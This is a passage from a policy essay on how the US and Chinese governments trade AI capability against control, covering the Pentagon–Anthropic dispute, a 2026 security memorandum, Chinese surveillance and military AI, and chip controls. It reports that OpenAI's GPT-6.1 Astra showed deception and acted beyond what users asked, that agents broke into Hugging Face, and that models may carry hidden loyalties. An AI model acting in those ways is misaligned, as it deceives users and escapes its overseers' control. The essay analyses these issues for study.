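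The judges disagreed about whether Hegseth was protecting the military or punishing a critic. If Judge Lin is right that he was punishing a critic, the case shows more about how a government treats dissent than about how it weighs ability against risk. But a government's response to dissent can also be part of how it judges risk, because rulers often treat public criticism, sometimes correctly, as a sign of disloyalty.

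The war also affected the courts. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The war helped Hegseth choose control by making judges reluctant to interfere. The formal models of generals and viziers leave out this effect because their rulers answer to no court. In a country with working courts, a foreign threat can give a leader more freedom to insist on loyalty.

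This one case refutes the claim that a threatened government always keeps its most capable supplier. But it can't show how the war changed Hegseth's choice, because he chose before the war began and had spoken of an AI race since January. Measuring the effect of an external threat would require a similar dispute in a calmer year. The phase-out also meant that commanders didn't have to give up Claude in the middle of a battle with nothing to replace it, which would have been the hardest version of the decision.

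### Written terms for control

On 5 June, Trump turned some lessons of the dispute into general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to ensure that developers design the AI the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means being able to monitor and correct a system. Steerability means being able to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Trump was therefore asking for something close to what researchers call alignment, although Hegseth had played down imperfect alignment five months earlier.

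The requirement is weaker than it looks because a developer can design a system to be steerable without anyone confirming that it is. The memorandum's main testing passage covers reliability and security but doesn't mention steerability or controllability. But Trump ordered more research on both, a test range for national security AI, and standard testing methods within 120 days, so later rules may be stricter.

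His terms for suppliers are much more specific. Companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but an agency head may grant an exception of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives". So in an emergency, an agency could keep a capable supplier it distrusts, as the military did with Claude, but would have to report this to the White House and set an end date.

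*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes assessments of the policy by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, who led responsible AI at the National Security Agency, thinks the policy requires both speed and safeguards instead of trading one for the other. Having both is possible while suppliers compete and testing is quick, but the 2026 dispute shows how soon the two can conflict. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's technology. He also doubts that people will trust the Trump White House to apply the policy responsibly.

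Nguyen points out that the policy doesn't settle who decides which uses are lawful. This matters because a supplier's power to switch off a system is dangerous in a battle but could be useful against a leader who gave illegal orders. For the same reason, Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups. A government that removes the supplier's power makes its army more dependable but loses a possible check on whoever commands it.

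### The model OpenAI did not release

AI companies sometimes choose caution despite competition. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. These measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions truthfully, both of which a ruler would want to know about any subordinate.

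OpenAI had been releasing models at "breakneck speed", writes Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, and it gave up one that people expected to be much better at working without human help. Race models predict that close competition will tempt a developer to cut corners, but OpenAI did not cut them here.

The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could keep selling it. A company with nothing else to offer, or a ruler about to lose a war, would have found it harder to wait. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it reports that it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. An autocrat who tested an AI system in secret would face much less scrutiny. The tests also caught only misbehaviour that the testers could see.

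The decision also affected the Pentagon. Hegseth's 30-day limit for putting new models into use starts when a company releases a model to the public, so it never started for GPT-6.1 Astra. His policy of adopting models quickly depended on developers doing some of the checking first. By then the military was replacing Claude partly with OpenAI's models. It had dropped Claude's developer for insisting on its own judgement about what AI could safely do, but it now relied on OpenAI's judgement about which models were safe to release.

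## Authoritarian governments: control over AI against capability

Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms and then sue it. Chinese AI companies have no such protection, so China's leaders have less reason to fear defiance from a domestic supplier. They may still distrust an AI system itself, a foreign company behind it, or the officers who would run it. Each kind of distrust calls for a different remedy, and most of the evidence comes from China.

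### Protest and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether Chinese police buy more facial-recognition AI after local unrest, and whether the technology helps them prevent further unrest. The study took 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them with police contracts from a government record of almost three million purchases.

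They compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), police bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Roughly 18 more incidents led to about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

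A booming city might have both more protests and more AI without one causing the other, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm can affect whether anyone joins them, but it has no obvious direct effect on what the police buy. Using only the unrest predicted from weather, they found an effect of 0.35 to 0.38. That estimate depends partly on how an algorithm randomly splits the data, and the median across 100 random starting points was 0.24. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size is probably closer to the lower figures.

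Testing whether the technology reduces unrest was harder, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how much unrest rose when the weather favoured it. One standard deviation more police AI reduced that rise by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras reduced it by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other public bodies reduced it. The second result suggests that the police AI mattered, and not just good local government.

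The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of its four versions it is significant only at the 10% level. In average weather, prefectures that had added more AI and cameras had more unrest, perhaps because unrest prompts purchases. The study therefore gives better evidence that AI limits sudden outbreaks of unrest than that it reduces unrest overall.

These purchases show that a domestic threat can increase a government's demand for capable technology, but they hardly test whether the threat makes it accept technology that might be disloyal. Face-matching software can misidentify people, but it can't defect to the protesters, and the party can easily put pressure on the Chinese companies that make it. In the earlier decision rule, d is therefore close to zero, and the police should buy the software whenever it helps at all, as every model of generals and viziers would predict.

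The program may also reduce the risk from people. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. In Paine's model, armies can stand aside during an uprising. A ruler who fears the same from his police is safer if he needs fewer of them on the street. Beraja and colleagues don't show that anyone bought the software for this reason, and the buyers were local police, not the national leadership.

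Control didn't seem to reduce capability here. Companies that won their first police contract after a period of high unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), surveillance supplies data for AI research, but censorship may hinder it. Censorship matters more for language models, because anyone can ask them about politics.

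### Rules on political content

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, some of them about China's political system. Without the second limit, a company could meet the standard by building a model that refused to discuss China at all.

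These rules are closer to a compulsory loyalty test than anything the Pentagon required of Claude, but they test only answers to predictable questions, so a system with hidden aims could pass easily. They mainly guard against a careless company letting its model spread forbidden ideas, and do little to prevent the AI from acting against the party.

They also exempt systems that a company or institution doesn't offer to the public. The first draft, from April 2023, also covered research and development and required all output to be true and accurate. The regulators relaxed both provisions within three months. They were probably worried about holding back Chinese companies, but that worry could equally have come from a wish for economic growth or from fear of the United States.

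Censorship seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly for most work. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions it had avoided, and reported that the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If the censorship had lowered those scores, removing it should have raised them.

Political control may reduce an AI's capability in less obvious areas. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time in ordinary tests, and about 27% of the time when testers told it the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an accidental effect of political training.

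The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Both committees want Americans to stop depending on these models, which gives them a reason to emphasize the risk. But if training a model to be politically loyal does weaken the code it writes, the Chinese army also gets weaker code when it uses that model.

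### Chinese military writing on trust

For years, Chinese military experts have written about distrusting AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to using military AI, and people from the army or the defence industry wrote at least 36 of those.

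Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead, but they still worried about AI that nobody could explain, that broke down in unfamiliar conditions, or that might start or escalate a war by mistake. Of the 20 examples in Bresnick's table, eight concern explainability and two concern controllability. Only one, that humans may be unable to control AI completely, comes close to a fear of misaligned AI. Elsewhere, some experts feared treachery from outside, in which an enemy corrupts training data or takes over a system.

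The experts generally favoured developing military AI despite their doubts, because they thought it offered the army its best chance of beating a stronger opponent. This fits the claim that a foreign threat pushes people towards capability. But nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, and Bresnick warns that the experts may have censored themselves. They also had no say over what the army would deploy.

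The PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, has repeatedly said that human commanders keep final authority over AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found 45 articles saying this in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI also rose over that period, from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing such a statement grew only from about 5% to 6%.

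Its usual reason is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. This sounds like military ethics, but it also matters for control because, as Harari noted, a ruler can threaten a commander with prison but not a chatbot. Lim found that the articles defended human command on operational grounds over 20 times as often as on grounds of party control, though the two are hard to separate in a party's army.

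### Machines in place of distrusted officers

The army's purchase requests give a different impression. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the army published in 2023 and 2024. They include tools that would predict political events, help choose targets and advise commanders. According to the paper, the army sees such tools as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Most of the projects were small and short, often lasting three to six months, so the army was probably still experimenting.

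Lim argues that Xi's purges show his distrust of commanders and that the turn to AI shows his hope that machines can replace what the purges removed. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* suggests that if corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to overcome possible disloyalty.

The same AI system may not solve both poor judgement and disloyalty. A tool that advises an officer with poor judgement leaves him in charge of his troops, and if he is also disloyal, better advice might make him a better plotter. To guard against disloyalty, the ruler needs a system that carries out his orders without going through the officer. The procurement requests are fairly good evidence of worry about officers' judgement, but the evidence that Xi wants AI because he fears disloyal officers is mostly that the purges and the purchases happened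 at the same time.

Even a tool that only gives advice could change whom a ruler appoints. In the earlier example of a beatable threat, the ruler should accept up to a 50% risk of betrayal to get the able general. Suppose AI advice raises his chance of survival from 0.40 to 0.60 under the loyal but mediocre general, and only from 0.80 to 0.85 under the able one. The highest acceptable risk drops to about 29%, so an able general with a 40% chance of betraying him is no longer worth appointing. A foreign threat could then lead the ruler to buy the best AI he can find and give it to loyal but mediocre subordinates.

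According to the China Leadership Monitor, Xi rarely dismissed operational commanders in earlier purges, possibly because he needed their expertise. He has since removed some of the most experienced ones. This would make sense if AI had made them easier to replace, but nobody has shown that Xi thinks it has. He may just have grown more afraid of them.

Lim sees a flaw in any plan to replace officers with machines. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate how ready their units are. An AI system that advises the leadership using their reports will repeat the exaggeration and make it look precise. The leadership knows that officers do this, because late in 2025 the Central Military Commission issued rules against "false war-preparedness" and invented training results. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine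 Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) likewise points to subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders.

The PLA Daily discusses both faked reports and bad training data, but Lim found no article among some 57,000 that connects the purges to the quality of military AI. An editor could hardly print that connection, so its absence is weak evidence of what officers privately understand.

The flaw affects some systems much more than others. As Lim acknowledges, a program that finds submarines from sonar recordings doesn't depend on what frightened officers write. A ruler could also collect data straight from vehicles and firing ranges, which would let him check his officers as well as train his AI. But a system that judges whether the army is ready for war needs some information that only people he distrusts can provide.

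### Central control and the need to delegate

Some analysts expect autocrats to be slow to use military AI because they dislike letting subordinates decide anything. The China specialist Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that the Chinese army's political commissars, who rank equally with commanders, may hinder fast decisions with AI. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, also thinks the army's centralised decision-making may keep it from getting the full benefit of AI advice. In this argument, leaders fear what their officers would do with the AI, even if the AI itself is perfectly reliable.

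But AI can also help a ruler avoid delegating. Probasco and colleagues found one request for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over more than 200 miles. With such a system, one trusted person near the capital could do work that now needs many officers.

This works only while the ruler can communicate with his weapons. Breaking Defense (2024) points out that a central headquarters needs hundreds or thousands of links to the units it commands, and that an enemy can jam, hack or bomb them. A weak enemy might leave most of the links working, but a strong one would force the ruler to let either officers or machines act on their own.

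According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a paper from the Chinese army's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone. The drone could then analyse video and help choose targets after losing contact with its operators.

A drone like this may hit the wrong ship, but it can't recruit other drones for a coup. A ruler who distrusts his officers might therefore let such machines act on their own sooner than a ruler who trusts them, and a foreign enemy good at jamming would push him to do so even sooner. This reasoning applies only to narrow systems, because an AI able to plan a whole campaign would pose the same dangers as an able general.

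### Foreign models and chips

The Chinese army appears to prefer DeepSeek, a domestic language model. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found a dozen army tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek in six months.

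DeepSeek, Alibaba and several other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. China's army can therefore run a model on its own network, where the maker can't watch it, change it or switch it off. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in October 2024 the army wanted models from another Chinese company, Zhipu, for a military office network where staff could adapt them. Running models this way removes most of what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic, but it doesn't rule out a secret loyalty that someone planted before the company published the model.

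American models pose a harder problem, and Chinese military researchers have found a partial way round it. AsiaOne describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used American models to help train their own through distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output. One army intelligence unit wrote that outside models were unsuitable for classified material. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that ran entirely inside military networks.

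Distillation gave them some of the American model's ability without leaving an American company in control of the result. But AsiaOne describes the code as sensitive, and they may have shown some of it to a foreign company in order to avoid depending on one. Anthropic also warns that distilled models may lose the original's safety features. An autocrat might welcome a model that refuses fewer orders, but the original developer would never have tested how it behaves.

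China's army still wants American chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an army laboratory that asked in May 2025 for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. American law bars the export of these chips to China.

In July 2025, another military buyer asked for a server with Nvidia's H20 chips. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator publicly questioned whether the same chip could be trusted, summoning Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in it.

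Costello (2026), who examined over 3,800 procurement records for the data company WireScreen, found that the Chinese army kept acquiring restricted Nvidia chips years after the American controls began. The controls did cause shortages. But many of the notices that McFaul and Bresnick read require domestic technology, and Jensen Huang said as Nvidia's chief executive that the Chinese army can't rely on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick don't know how many American chips the army uses. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI remain "shrouded in secrecy", and public tenders leave out whatever the army buys in secret.

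These buyers may have judged a foreign chip less dangerous than a foreign model. A chip on an isolated network has few ways to send data to its maker or receive commands, and engineers can keep it away from the most important systems. Russia has taken a similar risk in wartime. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in 2025 that the Russian V2U attack drone, which uses AI to find targets, contained an Nvidia module. Russia was using hardware designed in a country that was arming Ukraine, but a drone that flies only once gives a saboteur few opportunities.

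### Whether rivalry has loosened or tightened control

China's leaders at first responded to the American lead by letting their companies give models away. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that this openness has helped Chinese companies stay close to the best American models despite having far less computing power. Other people improve the published models, and the companies learn from the results. The government gave up control over who used Chinese AI and gained capability in return.

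In 2026 it began to take back some of that control. Officials met leading technology companies to discuss barring foreigners from the most advanced models, according to The News International's *Beijing wants to curb overseas access to China's leading AI models* (2026). Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) reports that in October the government restricted exports of 23 AI technologies, including advanced large models and agents. The government has also issued guidance to limit Chinese AI companies' use of foreign chips.

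The timing suggests that rivalry tightened these controls once Chinese models were good enough to be worth guarding. But the controls restrict where AI and chips go. None involves checking whom a model serves, so a government could keep its best model at home and still know nothing about any hidden aims the model has.

The move away from foreign chips is also weak evidence of distrust, because the United States has been restricting the supply. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that some Chinese companies avoided the restrictions by renting computers abroad, until new American rules limited this in November 2026. These companies used American computing power when they could get it. If Washington lifted the restrictions and Beijing still told its army and companies not to buy American chips, that would be better evidence that China's leaders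 distrust them.
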